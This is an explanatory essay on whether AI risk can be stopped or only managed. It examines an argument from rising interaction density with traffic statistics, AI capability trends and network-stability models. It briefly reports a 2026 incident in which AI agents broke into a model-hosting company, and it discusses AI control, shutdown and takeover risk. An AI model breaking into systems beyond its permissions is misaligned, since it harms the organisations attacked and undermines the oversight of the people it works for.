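# Can AI Risk Be Stopped or Only Managed? The Argument from Rising Interaction Density

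## The argument and its terms

The argument from rising interaction density holds that the most anyone can do about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is limit the harm. It starts from the observation that people, machines and institutions affect one another more and more often, through messages, trades, flights and calls from one computer program to another. Proponents treat AI as one case of this growth, which they believe makes catastrophes more likely and cannot be stopped. Opponents reply that governments and companies can still slow AI down, cap it or stop it.

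Set out step by step, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Interactions and data flows grow exponentially.
2. AI is one instance of that growth.
3. More interactions mean more risk.
4. Nobody can halt the growth.
5. So people can only manage the risk.

The argument combines ideas from sociology, history, network theory and writing on AI risk, and not all of the people who contributed those ideas accepted the full argument. No known founding text sets out all five claims under the name "interaction density".

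### Growth, volume and density

Here, an interaction is one event in which a person, machine or institution affects another. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) uses a broader description, a number that "keeps going up faster". After ten years, a quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large, while one that doubles every two years is 32 times as large.

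The number of possible interactions also climbs quickly as a group gets bigger, for a different reason. In a group of N members, each can pair with N − 1 others. Multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of possible pairs is

N(N − 1)/2

Ten members can form 45 pairs and 100 members can form 4,950, so a tenfold rise in membership brings a 110-fold rise in possible pairs. This growth is quadratic, meaning that the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of members, N. It is exponential only if membership grows exponentially, in which case the number of pairs doubles in about half the time membership takes to double.

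Interaction density measures how much of its potential for interaction a system uses. One measure, which network researchers call connectance, divides the number of links in use by the number of possible pairs. Another counts how many interactions each member has in a given time. The two can move in opposite directions, so anyone who claims that the world is getting denser has to specify which measure they mean. If a group of ten members uses 9 of its 45 possible pairs, then grows to 100 members who use 495 of their 4,950, connectance halves from 20% to 10%, while the average number of links per member rises from 1.8 to 9.9.

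Volume is the total number of interactions, or the total amount of data they carry. If two people switch from exchanging letters to exchanging videos, much more data flows between them, but connectance stays the same. Internet traffic figures measure volume, so they cannot show on their own whether density has risen.

AI affects both quantities through AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a browser or a command line. If 100 people each use one agent, and the agents can contact people and one another, the group has 200 members and 19,900 possible pairs, about four times as many pairs as before. The formula gives only the number of possible pairs, so finding out how many actually interact requires evidence.

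### Risk, stopping and managing

The third claim mixes systemic risk with existential risk. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through the links of a system and damages much of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) locates this risk in the way AI systems interact with each other and with markets, democratic institutions and social networks, and adds that harm can arise even when every system works as intended. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a definition of existential risk that covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A market crash can spread through a dense network without affecting humanity's long-run prospects, so evidence that density causes systemic failures does not by itself show that it creates existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential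 Risk* offers one possible link between the two by distinguishing a decisive catastrophe, which happens abruptly, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up.

*Stopping* means halting or capping the development of a dangerous technology, temporarily or permanently. *Managing* means letting development continue while lowering the chance or the size of harm. These are the ends of a range, with a permanent ban at one extreme. A pause suspends work for a fixed period or until developers meet some condition. A cap allows work up to a limit, such as a maximum amount of training compute, the calculation used to train an AI model. A slowdown lengthens the doubling time. Audits, monitoring and liability rules belong at the managing end because they let developers set the pace.

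Managing AI risk also involves a good deal of stopping on a small scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three things people need when safety depends on their intervention: enough knowledge to see that something is wrong, time to act, and a practical way to halt or restrict the system. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards, which leaves it little ability to manage the risk. Both sides can therefore agree that operators should be able to switch off a single system, but they disagree about whether anyone can switch off the technology as a whole.

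Both approaches also act on a system that changes in response. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that AI harms emerge from interactions among algorithms, institutions, markets and users, and that intervening in such a system reconfigures it instead of simply removing risk. The paper directs this argument at regulation that sorts AI systems into risk classes, but it applies equally to a ban, which might move development elsewhere, and to a safety rule, which might change what companies build.

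### Which claims carry the conclusion

The conclusion depends most on the fourth claim. If people can halt the growth, they have an alternative to managing the risk, whether or not the other premises are true.

The argument depends much less on the growth being exponential. Interactions that grew linearly, or levelled off at a high number, could still produce dangers that somebody has to manage; exponential growth makes the task more urgent. Some kinds of interaction could plausibly level off. HKS Student Policy Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth* describes how connected devices and data streams kept multiplying while the hours people could give them stayed fixed, until human attention became the bottleneck. AI agents may loosen that limit, since one program can answer another without a person reading either message.

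The second claim, that AI is an instance of the wider growth, can be read in two ways. One reading is that AI is a product of the growth. Physics Today's *The rule of information*, for example, treats deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, as one of the exponentially growing tasks people set their computers. On this reading, stopping AI would leave most of the growth in place. The other reading is that AI is a large source of new interactions, so restricting it would slow the growth directly.

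On both readings, the argument moves from a claim about a whole trend to a claim about one part of it, and this seems to be its weakest step. People can stop particular things within a trend even if they can't stop the trend itself. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, recalls that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, largely dealt with the ozone hole. The treaty did not require halting industrial growth. To rule out something similar for AI, a defender of the argument needs a reason specific to AI, such as its military value or how easily it can be copied.

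The third claim could also be false on its own. More contact may bring more help as well as more harm, and total risk need not rise if each interaction becomes safer as fast as the number of interactions grows. But this would not show that AI is safe, because a single very capable system might be dangerous even in a sparsely connected world. A much shorter argument, that AI is dangerous and nobody can stop it, therefore reaches the same conclusion. Interaction density is a reason to believe those two statements, but a reader who rejects it may still accept both.

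The last step also has a gap. Even if nobody can halt the growth, it might still be possible to slow it, and that can make a large difference. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. It also doesn't follow that managing will succeed, because a danger that can't be stopped might be impossible to manage too.

### Where the ideas come from

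The phrase "interaction density" is older than the argument. Titus (1965), in *On Urban Population Densities*, a planning thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used it for social pressure in crowded cities, which he related to how often and how intensely people interact. The underlying idea goes back to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. In *Division of Labor, Book 2*, completed as a dissertation in 1893, Durkheim (1902) argued that "dynamic density" causes work to split into ever more specialised occupations. Dynamic density is the number of people in close enough contact to act on one another, together with the exchange that results. He distinguished it from volume, the total number of people. Density rises as populations settle closely, cities grow, and transport and communication become easier and faster. People who do the same work in the same place then compete harder,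 and they escape this by specialising, since a shoemaker does not compete with a hatter.

Durkheim thought that science, art and economic life develop in this way out of necessity, whether or not anyone intends it. This is close to the fourth claim, although he allowed for deliberate effort. His account does not support the third claim, because it holds that density first sharpens conflict and then relieves it through the division of labour.

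The argument's growth curve comes from the American historian Henry Adams. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he reckoned that the world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he judged accurate enough. He then proposed a law of history that would not "relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". He called resistance to it "futile and fatal" and predicted that the bombs of his day would double in force and number every decade. His evidence is thin for such a broad law. He more or less admits to choosing a rate that suits him for the centuries before 1800, and he concedes that if the human mind behaves like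 a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

The mathematician John von Neumann stated the conclusion as early as 1955 in "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay Nielsen quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. He argued that because their effects now reached the whole earth, societies could no longer absorb accelerating technological change by spreading over a larger area. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and that the only safety available was relative and lay in day-to-day judgement.

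The closest thing to a full modern statement of the argument comes from complexity science, the study of systems whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, as an amplifier of conflicts that societies already contain. On this account, slow information and slow institutions used to keep the damage from incoherent policies local and partly reversible. More capable AI removes these delays and ties economic, political and social life more tightly together, so old contradictions break out faster than institutions can adapt. The paper cites the 2010 Flash Crash in the stock market, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the supply failures of the COVID-19 pandemic and the Soviet nuclear false alarm of 1983. These cases show that speed and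 tight links can turn a fault into a crisis, but because all of them are failures or near-failures, they cannot show how often fast, dense systems avoid one.

Sornette and his co-authors call it naive to believe that "technological progress can simply be halted". Yet they also say that the present growth cannot continue indefinitely, so it may stop by itself even if nobody can stop it. They expect a change of regime around 2050, give or take twenty years. Their remedies include both stopping and managing. Alongside audits and liability rules, they propose compulsory delays for irreversible decisions, limits on the speed and scale of deployment, and ways to pause deployment when systemic risks appear. They dismiss a general halt to progress but leave considerable room for halting particular uses of AI.

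A more fatalistic version appeared in an online forum in 2026, after AI agents belonging to the developer OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation counts that episode among recent safety incidents that were "notably multi-agent". The forum author holds that nobody will stop AI, just as nobody has stopped climate change, because people do not handle such problems rationally. The author also thinks control from outside is no longer realistic, since people are part of the system that contains AI, and sees only a narrow window in which to establish communication and cooperation with it. This goes further than the fifth claim, because managing normally includes some control. It also bases the fourth claim on human psychology, whereas Adams had appealed to something like a law of physics, so a reader can doubt one basis without doubting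 the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* partly answers the point about control by treating it as a property of the whole arrangement of people, permissions, monitoring and emergency procedures. Control can be lost in one part of such an arrangement and kept in another.

People who worry about AI use the runaway-growth half of the argument much more often than the dense-systems half. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk, found ten speakers who said that runaway technology outpaces human control and one who appealed to the fragility of complex systems.

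The opposing view holds that AI development consists of decisions, and that people can decide otherwise. Nielsen met staff at AI companies who quoted a "probability of doom" as though their own choices had no effect on it, and he objects to this habit. He points out that world population growth also looked exponential, unstoppable and probably calamitous in the 1970s and 1980s, until urbanisation, birth control and better food production mostly defused the problem. He does not conclude that AI will turn out as well, and in 2023 he thought the danger from superhuman AI was rapidly getting worse. The population example shows that an alarming trend can slow, but this happened largely through millions of private decisions and broad social change. His other example, the Montreal Protocol, is a better precedent for stopping a technology on purpose, because governments agreed on a restriction and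 carried it out.

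## How fast interactions and data flows are growing

Researchers have measured data flows for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on the argument's first claim. Interactions are harder to count. The main data series are all still rising, but most are rising more slowly than before. AI models' abilities are growing much faster than any of them.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles every

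ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 23% a year, that is 0.693/0.207, or about 3.3 years. If the doubling time keeps getting longer, growth is slower than exponential.

### The baseline, 1986 to 2007

The usual historical baseline comes from *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* by Hilbert and López (2011). They tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. They measured stored and transmitted information in "optimally compressed" bytes, meaning the space it would take up after efficient compression, so that a switch to a less efficient file format wouldn't look like growth. They estimated that in 2007 humanity could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes, communicate almost 2 × 10²¹ bytes and carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second on general-purpose computers.

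The four capacities grew at very different rates:

| Capacity | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | about 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | about 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | about 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 11.9 years | 3.4-fold |

Hilbert and López, quoted in Mother Jones' *technological brain grows* (2011), wrote that these capacities were growing "at clearly exponential rates". That description fits computing better than broadcasting, whose capacity took twelve years to double. A 21-year average also can't show that the rate was steady throughout.

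Two-way telecommunication comes closest to interaction as the argument uses the word. Storing data involves no contact, and a computer can run calculations for months without exchanging a message. Yet even in this baseline, computing, the main input to AI, grew far faster than communication between people.

### Internet, mobile and cross-border traffic

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) that internet users sent and received 7.3 zettabytes of data over fixed connections and 1.5 zettabytes over mobile ones in 2025. A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. Since 2021, fixed traffic has grown by an average of 16% a year and mobile traffic by 19%. At those rates, fixed traffic doubles every 4.7 years and mobile traffic every 4.0 years.

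Fixed and mobile internet traffic both grew faster around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In ITU's *Despite the rise of mobile broadband* (2023), fixed traffic rises from 1,991 exabytes in 2019 to 4,378 in 2022 and mobile traffic from 419 to 913, about 30% a year in each case. Growth in fixed traffic slowed to 10% between 2021 and 2022, but ITU's *Growth in Internet traffic remains strong* (2024) and the 2025 estimates both imply that it has since recovered to about 18% a year. According to ITU, only 29% of countries reported fixed traffic and 37% reported mobile traffic, so small changes in these totals from one year to the next may mean little.

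*Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* (2026), from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, shows that monthly mobile traffic rose from just over 30 exabytes in the second quarter of 2019 to 220 exabytes seven years later, an average of about 33% a year. Yearly growth fell from above 80% seven years ago to below 20% by early 2025, then edged up again, according to Fierce Network's *Ericsson predicts more FWA, uplink traffic as network demand transforms* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, traffic reached 229 exabytes a month, up 22% in a year (Ericsson, 2026). At that rate it doubles every three and a half years. Ericsson forecasts 582 exabytes a month in 2032, which implies that growth will slow to about 16% a year.

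Cross-border links have the longest record. TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, tracks the capacity of international internet connections. Its figures show annual growth falling from 68% in 2008 to 40% in 2012 (Cablefax, *bad news good news for global internet capacity*), 28% in 2022 (Data Centre Solutions, *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*, 2022) and 23% in 2025 (Brodsky, 2025). Growth was 23% again in 2026, when capacity reached 2,259 terabits per second (Brodsky, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, 2026). At these rates, the doubling time rose from about 16 months in 2008 to 3.3 years in 2025 and stayed there in 2026. These figures measure capacity, but Brodsky finds that international traffic grows at much the same pace.

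Cross-border capacity has kept close to a constant doubling time over the past few years, but over the whole period since 2008 its growth has clearly been slower than exponential. The amount added each year is still rising. Between 2025 and 2026 the world added 424 terabits per second, more than five times its entire international capacity in 2012. These additions may matter more than the percentage growth rate to someone worried about the load on institutions.

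TeleGeography also measures how much international bandwidth is in use, including on private networks. Mauldin (2025), in *Used International Bandwidth Reaches New Heights*, reported that demand growth fell from 45% in 2020 to 29% in 2024. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts growth of 24% a year between 2025 and 2035. If that is right, the slowdown is nearly over, and demand will grow more than eightfold in ten years.

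The number of people online is much closer to its limit. ITU (2026) estimates 6.3 billion internet users in 2026, up from 6.1 billion the year before. That is 76% of the world's population, so the number of users cannot double again unless the population grows. The number of possible pairs of users rose by only about 7% in the year. Most of the growth in traffic must therefore come from more data per person, or from machines.

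### Why bytes are a poor count of interactions

More data per person doesn't necessarily mean more interactions. Suppose a text message takes up one kilobyte and an hour of high-definition video takes up three gigabytes. One person watching a film for an hour then generates as much traffic as three million messages, which could connect thousands of people, but watching the film creates no new connections.

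Video accounts for about 75% of mobile traffic, according to Ericsson. If people doubled the amount of video they watched and halved everything else they did online, mobile traffic would still rise by more than 60%. Total traffic can therefore grow rapidly while most kinds of interaction decline sharply. It can also understate growth in interactions, because a stock exchange order or an instruction from one program to another uses very little data. A large rise in such exchanges might barely change the total.

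Traffic statistics therefore support what the first claim says about data flows much better than what it says about interactions.

### Counting contacts directly

Cities offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare how much people interact in places of different sizes. Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, compared cities in the United States, China and Europe using the formula

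Y = Y₀N^β

where Y is some quantity for the whole city, N is its population and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent β gives the effect of size. If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice as much of the quantity. If β is above 1, it has more than twice as much. Bettencourt and colleagues found exponents of 1.12 for total wages in the United States, 1.27 for new patents and 1.16 for serious crime, but only 0.77 for the number of petrol stations. Large cities thus get by with less infrastructure per person while producing more of what people create, or suffer, through contact with one another. The contact itself was an explanation for the pattern, and the study did not count it.

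In *The Scaling of Human Interactions with City Size*, Schläpfer and colleagues (2014) used phone records from Portugal and the United Kingdom to count people's contacts. Two people were contacts if each had called the other. In Portugal, the total number of contacts in a city grew with its population, with an exponent of about 1.12.

If people in a city of 500,000 have an average of ten contacts each, a city of one million has 2^1.12, or about 2.17, times as many contacts in total, which is 10.9 per person. For the average to reach twenty, a city would have to be more than 300 times as large as the first.

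Contacts per person rise by about 9% here, but connectance, the other measure of interaction density, falls by nearly half because the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. Schläpfer and colleagues also found that two contacts of the same person were about as likely to know each other in a large city as in a small one. People in large cities seem to have social circles that are about as close-knit but somewhat larger.

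This supports the idea that bigger populations interact more per head, which Durkheim could only argue from history. But the effect is small, far smaller than the growth in data traffic. The study compares different cities over the same period, so it can't show that contacts are increasing from year to year. Its phone call data also leaves out meetings, letters and messages between machines.

### Where AI fits

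If AI is one case of the general growth in interactions, its progress should be related to the growth in traffic, but the two have quite different speeds. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. HKS Student Policy Review gives a doubling time of roughly seven months, but newer measurements show faster doubling. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put it at 89 days for models released since 2024, against about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the exact pace is uncertain.

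Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has no natural zero, so its growth can't be expressed as a doubling time. Its scores can rise steadily while a quantity such as task length grows exponentially.

| Quantity | Recent doubling time |
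|---|---|
| Fixed internet traffic | 4.7 years |
| Mobile network traffic | 3.5 years |
| International internet capacity | 3.3 years |
| Generative AI's share of traffic on one mobile network | 7.6 months |
| Length of task that AI models complete half the time | about 3 to 7 months |

Traffic growth also barely changed while AI sped up. Growth in mobile traffic did pick up slightly, but Wood (2026), in *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, dates the change to the second half of 2025 and says that AI is not the driver. This suggests that AI is mostly a separate trend with its own inputs, including computing power, training data, better algorithms and a lot of money. AI still benefited from the wider growth, because developers trained language models on text that people had put online and used the internet to reach hundreds of millions of users quickly.

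AI could also become a large cause of new interactions. Ericsson's June Mobility Report (2026) calls AI's growth explosive and predicts that AI agents in devices, vehicles and cities will change data traffic patterns. The measured effect is still tiny. On one operator's network that Ericsson analysed, consumer use of generative AI rose from 0.06% to 0.31% of mobile data in 18 months, doubling about every seven and a half months. Ericsson warns against assuming the same growth elsewhere.

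AI's share of data traffic probably understates its share of interactions, because text conversations with a chatbot use little data. The proportion of data that users send also suggests this. Users normally send about 10% of mobile data and receive 90%, since most of it is video. In Ericsson's analysis, they sent about 30% of generative AI data, as one would expect if using AI is closer to a conversation.

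The Finnish company Nokia forecasts a fourfold rise in network traffic by 2035, with AI accounting for 44% of the total, as reported by Baburajan (2026) in *Nokia Forecasts Global Network Traffic to Reach 3,789 EB per Month*. AI would then generate more traffic than all uses of the network do now. Traffic from everything else would also more than double, so AI would be adding to a trend that continues without it. Nokia and Ericsson both sell network equipment, so they gain when operators prepare for heavy growth. TeleGeography is more cautious and says that nobody can separate AI's share of international demand from the rest.

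Automated traffic predates today's AI agents. HKS Student Policy Review attributes half of internet traffic to bots, citing a 2023 report by the security company Imperva. These bots include search-engine crawlers, trading programs and customer-service software. Since video for human viewers takes up so much data, the figure makes more sense as a share of requests than as a share of bytes. It also came before most of the recent growth in agents. There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of how many agents run at once or how often they contact one another. This is a serious gap because agents affect interaction density more directly than any other part of AI.

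Without counts, growth is easy to exaggerate. HKS Student Policy Review suggests that network activity among bots could grow in line with n!, the factorial of their number, which for ten bots is 3,628,800. But ten bots can form only 45 pairs, and even if every possible group of two or more held its own conversation, there would be only about a thousand conversations. The factorial is the number of orders in which the bots could line up, which has little to do with the number of links between them. Agents might still become very numerous and communicate a great deal, but the mathematics of networks doesn't guarantee growth on that scale.

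AI has its own inputs, so a government could restrict them while ordinary traffic kept growing. The growth of traffic is therefore little reason to think that AI cannot be stopped.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

The standard objection to any forecast of this kind is that nothing grows exponentially forever. Bacteria in a dish double at a steady rate until they run short of food or space. Their numbers then follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

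r(1 − x/K)

where x is the present size, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when x is very small. At 10% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90% of its original rate, so early measurements say almost nothing about where the ceiling is. Halfway up, the rate has fallen by half.

An essay in HKS Student Policy Review gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of this shape. Energy use rose tenfold between 1750 and 1900, and output grew quickly until scarce resources and diminishing returns slowed it. The essay predicts the same for AI as power, chips and data run short. Other sceptics add that once a model has been trained on most of what people have written, little writing of the same quality is left to train it on, and that new knowledge often requires experiments, which take time however fast the computer is.

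The usual reply is that one technology's S-curve can begin before another's has flattened, so the total keeps climbing. Mobile traffic is a small example. In 2019 it was about 30 exabytes a month and growing by about 80% a year. By early 2025 it was about 170 exabytes a month and growing by about 20% a year. A logistic curve drawn through those two points has a ceiling of roughly 220 to 240 exabytes a month. Traffic reached 229 by late 2026 and was still growing by 22% a year, although growth on the curve would have almost stopped at that level. *Mobile data traffic* (2025), from the Swiss communications regulator ComCom, attributes the continuing growth mainly to customers moving to newer generations of mobile technology. Mobile networks have also taken on home broadband, so some of the growth may be traffic moved from fixed lines rather than new contact.

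Such extensions are common but not guaranteed. The growth rate of international capacity fell by two-thirds between 2008 and 2025, despite several generations of equipment. For AI, the limit on training text may be less strict than it appears. People learn to reason from far less text than a language model needs, so more efficient learning is at least possible. METR's measurements show no slowdown yet, and the doubling time has become shorter. That doesn't rule out an S-curve, since its early part would look much the same.

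Even a definite limit would not be very reassuring if it were high. Suppose AI models could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and that this length doubled every four months for only two more years before levelling off. After those six doublings, the models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about six months, with the same success rate.

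## How a denser network can become less stable

Growth in interactions matters to the argument only if it makes catastrophes more likely. Several mathematical models bear on this third claim. In some, a system suddenly becomes unstable as it gains links, while in others the extra links protect it, at least for a while.

### May's limit

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, showed that randomly wired systems become less stable as they gain more parts and more links. Ecologists had once expected food webs with more species and more links to be steadier. May's result covers any set of quantities that affect one another, so people have applied it well beyond animal populations.

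A system has S parts, all at rest. On its own, each part would return to rest after a small push, and the strength of this self-correction is set at 1. Connectance, C, is the chance that one part directly affects another. Each effect is as likely to push up as down, and its typical size is σ (sigma).

Now disturb the system slightly. Each part feels pushes from about SC others. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to σ times SC. But about half push up and half push down, so they partly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of their number. The combined push is therefore about σ√(SC), against a self-correction of 1. When S is large, the system is almost surely stable if

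σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if the left-hand side is above 1.

The rigorous version uses eigenvalues, which give the rate at which each pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. Allesina and Tang (2012) explain in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* that the eigenvalues of a large random system fill a circle of radius σ√(SC) centred on −1. A disturbance grows if its eigenvalue has a positive real part, so the system becomes unstable when the edge of the circle crosses zero.

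In a system with 100 parts and σ = 0.3, the limit on connectance is 1/(0.3² × 100), or about 0.11. At C = 0.10, each part has about 10 direct influences, σ√(SC) is 0.95, and disturbances die away. At C = 0.15, each part has about 15, σ√(SC) is 1.16, and some disturbances grow. The shift from stability to instability is more abrupt in larger systems.

SC is the average number of other members that affect each member. May's limit therefore depends on links per member, and a network can approach it even while its connectance falls. When the group in the earlier example grows from ten members to 100, links per member rise more than fivefold, so the largest σ at which the group stays stable drops from about 0.75 to 0.32.

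The strength of the links affects stability more than their number does. If σ halves, each member can have four times as many links before the system reaches the limit. In the Portuguese phone records, people in a city twice as large had about 9% more contacts each. A fall of about 4% in the typical strength of a contact would offset the effect of those extra contacts on stability.

One of the two main weaknesses of May's result as support for the third claim is that it describes random systems, and real ones are not random. Allesina and Tang repeated the analysis for different kinds of relationship, with 10% connectance and the same typical strength throughout. Random systems exceeded the stability limit at 41 species. Predator-prey systems, where one side gains what the other loses, exceeded it at 303, and systems with a mixture of competition and mutual benefit exceeded it at 15. When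 two parts push each other in the same direction, disturbances reinforce themselves, whereas a predator that multiplies reduces its own food supply. By analogy, a market in which falling prices attract buyers should be steadier than one in which they trigger more sales, even if both have the same number of links.

But realistic structure doesn't necessarily make a network more stable. When Allesina and Tang arranged predator–prey links in a pattern ecologists use to imitate real food webs, the largest system that was stable at least half the time shrank from 314 species to 149.

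The other weakness is that the result concerns small disturbances near a resting point. An unstable system moves away from that point, but it may settle at another one or fluctuate without collapsing, so May's limit does not measure how much damage instability would cause.

### Cascades at middling density

Damage that spreads from part to part needs a different model. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied a population in which everyone starts in one state, "off", and can switch permanently to "on". Switching might mean adopting a fashion, selling a share or suffering a power failure. The model works as follows:

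1. Everyone has some number of neighbours, assigned at random.
2. Everyone has a threshold, the fraction of neighbours who must be on before they switch too.
3. One person, chosen at random, switches on.
4. The others check their neighbours and switch if the fraction has reached their threshold.
5. The process continues until nobody else switches.

With a threshold of 18%, a single neighbour's switch is enough to make someone with five neighbours switch (one in five is 20%), but not someone with six (one in six is under 17%). Watts calls people "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can make them switch. A cascade that starts from one person can become large only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the network.

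Whether they do depends on a number much like the reproduction number of a disease. Call people exposed when one of their neighbours has switched on. An exposed person with five neighbours or fewer switches and exposes the rest of them, while anyone with more stays off and exposes nobody. A large cascade is possible if each exposed person exposes more than one other on average. At a threshold of 18%, Watts's formula gives these values:

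| Average number of neighbours | People newly exposed per exposed person | Large cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.3 | No |

A change can't spread far in a very sparse network because the network consists of small disconnected pieces. When the network is very dense, most people have so many neighbours that one neighbour switching isn't enough to make them switch too. By the formula, a change can spread widely only when the average number of neighbours is between just over one and about 5.8.

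Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, many small and a few large. Near the upper limit, almost every shock dies out, but the rare cascade that doesn't spreads through nearly the whole system. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 members with an average of 6.14 neighbours, a little beyond the formula's limit for an infinitely large network, Watts recorded only one large cascade, and it reached every member. The shock that started it looked like all the others. A long period without a large cascade is therefore not enough to distinguish a safe network from one just inside the range where large cascades can happen.

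In this model, growing density first creates the risk of large cascades, then makes them rarer and larger, and finally removes the risk. But the final stage protects only against small shocks. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* points out that the size of a cascade also depends on how many members switch at the start. A dense network that withstands one failure may therefore still suffer a large cascade if fifty members fail at once.

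The safe upper region also disappears if a single contact is enough to spread the problem. Diseases and self-copying computer programs spread this way, so someone with a hundred contacts is more exposed than someone with five. In the standard disease model in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), an outbreak can spread widely once the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate exceeds one divided by the average number of links per member. If that ratio is 0.2, widespread outbreaks become possible above an average of five links, with no upper limit at which the danger ends. The third claim is therefore much more convincing for contagion by single contact than for panics and fashions that need several neighbours to take hold.

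### Banks and power grids

Links between banks pass losses on but also divide them among more banks. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, modelled banks that borrow from one another and owe money to depositors and other outside creditors, whom they must pay first. A bank's cushion is what it has left after paying those outside creditors. The result depends on whether one bank's loss exceeds the combined cushions of all the banks.

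In a hypothetical network of 20 banks, each has a cushion of $5 million, or $100 million in total, and the banks owe one another enough for losses to spread. One bank loses $62 million. Its cushion covers $5 million, leaving $57 million to fall on its creditors. If it owes equal amounts to all 19 other banks, each loses $3 million and survives. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes everything to the next, one creditor bears the whole $57 million, fails and passes on $52 million. Twelve banks, including the first, fail before the remaining loss is absorbed.

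A loss of $120 million is more than all the cushions together, and the fully linked network then does as badly as the ring:

| Loss at one bank | Ring of 20 | All 20 linked | Two separate groups of ten, each fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62 million | 12 fail | 1 fails | 10 fail |
| $120 million | 20 fail | 20 fail | 10 fail |

Separate groups do better against the large loss because it stops at the edge of the group, and the failed banks' depositors and other outside creditors bear the rest. Against the smaller loss, separate groups do much worse than the fully linked network because only ten cushions can absorb it. Choosing the best structure therefore requires an estimate of how large the shocks will be. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) reports that Gai and Kapadia, using a different model, also found connected networks sturdier in general but more likely to fail completely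 in a large shock.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that if every debt between banks grows by the same factor, the system becomes more fragile whatever its structure. The links are the same as before, but each bank has more at stake in the others. This supports a version of the third claim based on the size of what passes along each link, but gives no such general support to the version based on the number of links.

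In power grids, trouble spreads in the form of load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) represents load as grains of sand dropped at random on two networks. Each point can hold a limited number of grains. When a point overflows, it sheds one grain to each neighbour, which may then overflow too. A few grains disappear as they move, so the networks never fill up.

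Brummitt and his co-authors then added links between the two networks, each of which had 2,000 points. As the share of points with an outside link rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, or roughly 150 points, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network fell by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed the excess load. Beyond 7.5%, the chance rose again, because cascades that began in the neighbour could spread across more easily. Each new link also let the points hold more load, which fed larger cascades.

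The two networks' largest joint cascades kept growing slightly as links were added, so the combined system had no such safe middle. As with the banks, the amount the system carried did more harm than the pattern of its connections. Most of the growth came from the extra load, and the largest joint cascades hardly grew when the researchers redirected existing links from inside each network to the other instead of adding new ones.

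The model leaves out the laws of electricity, so 7.5% is not a target for any actual grid. The researchers did find similar behaviour using maps of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which had 439 and 504 points and eight links between them. They also found that if one network has more capacity than the other, the best level of linking is higher for the stronger network than for the weaker, about 30% against 5% in one simulation. No single level suits both owners, and neither has a reason to count the cascades its network sends into the other.

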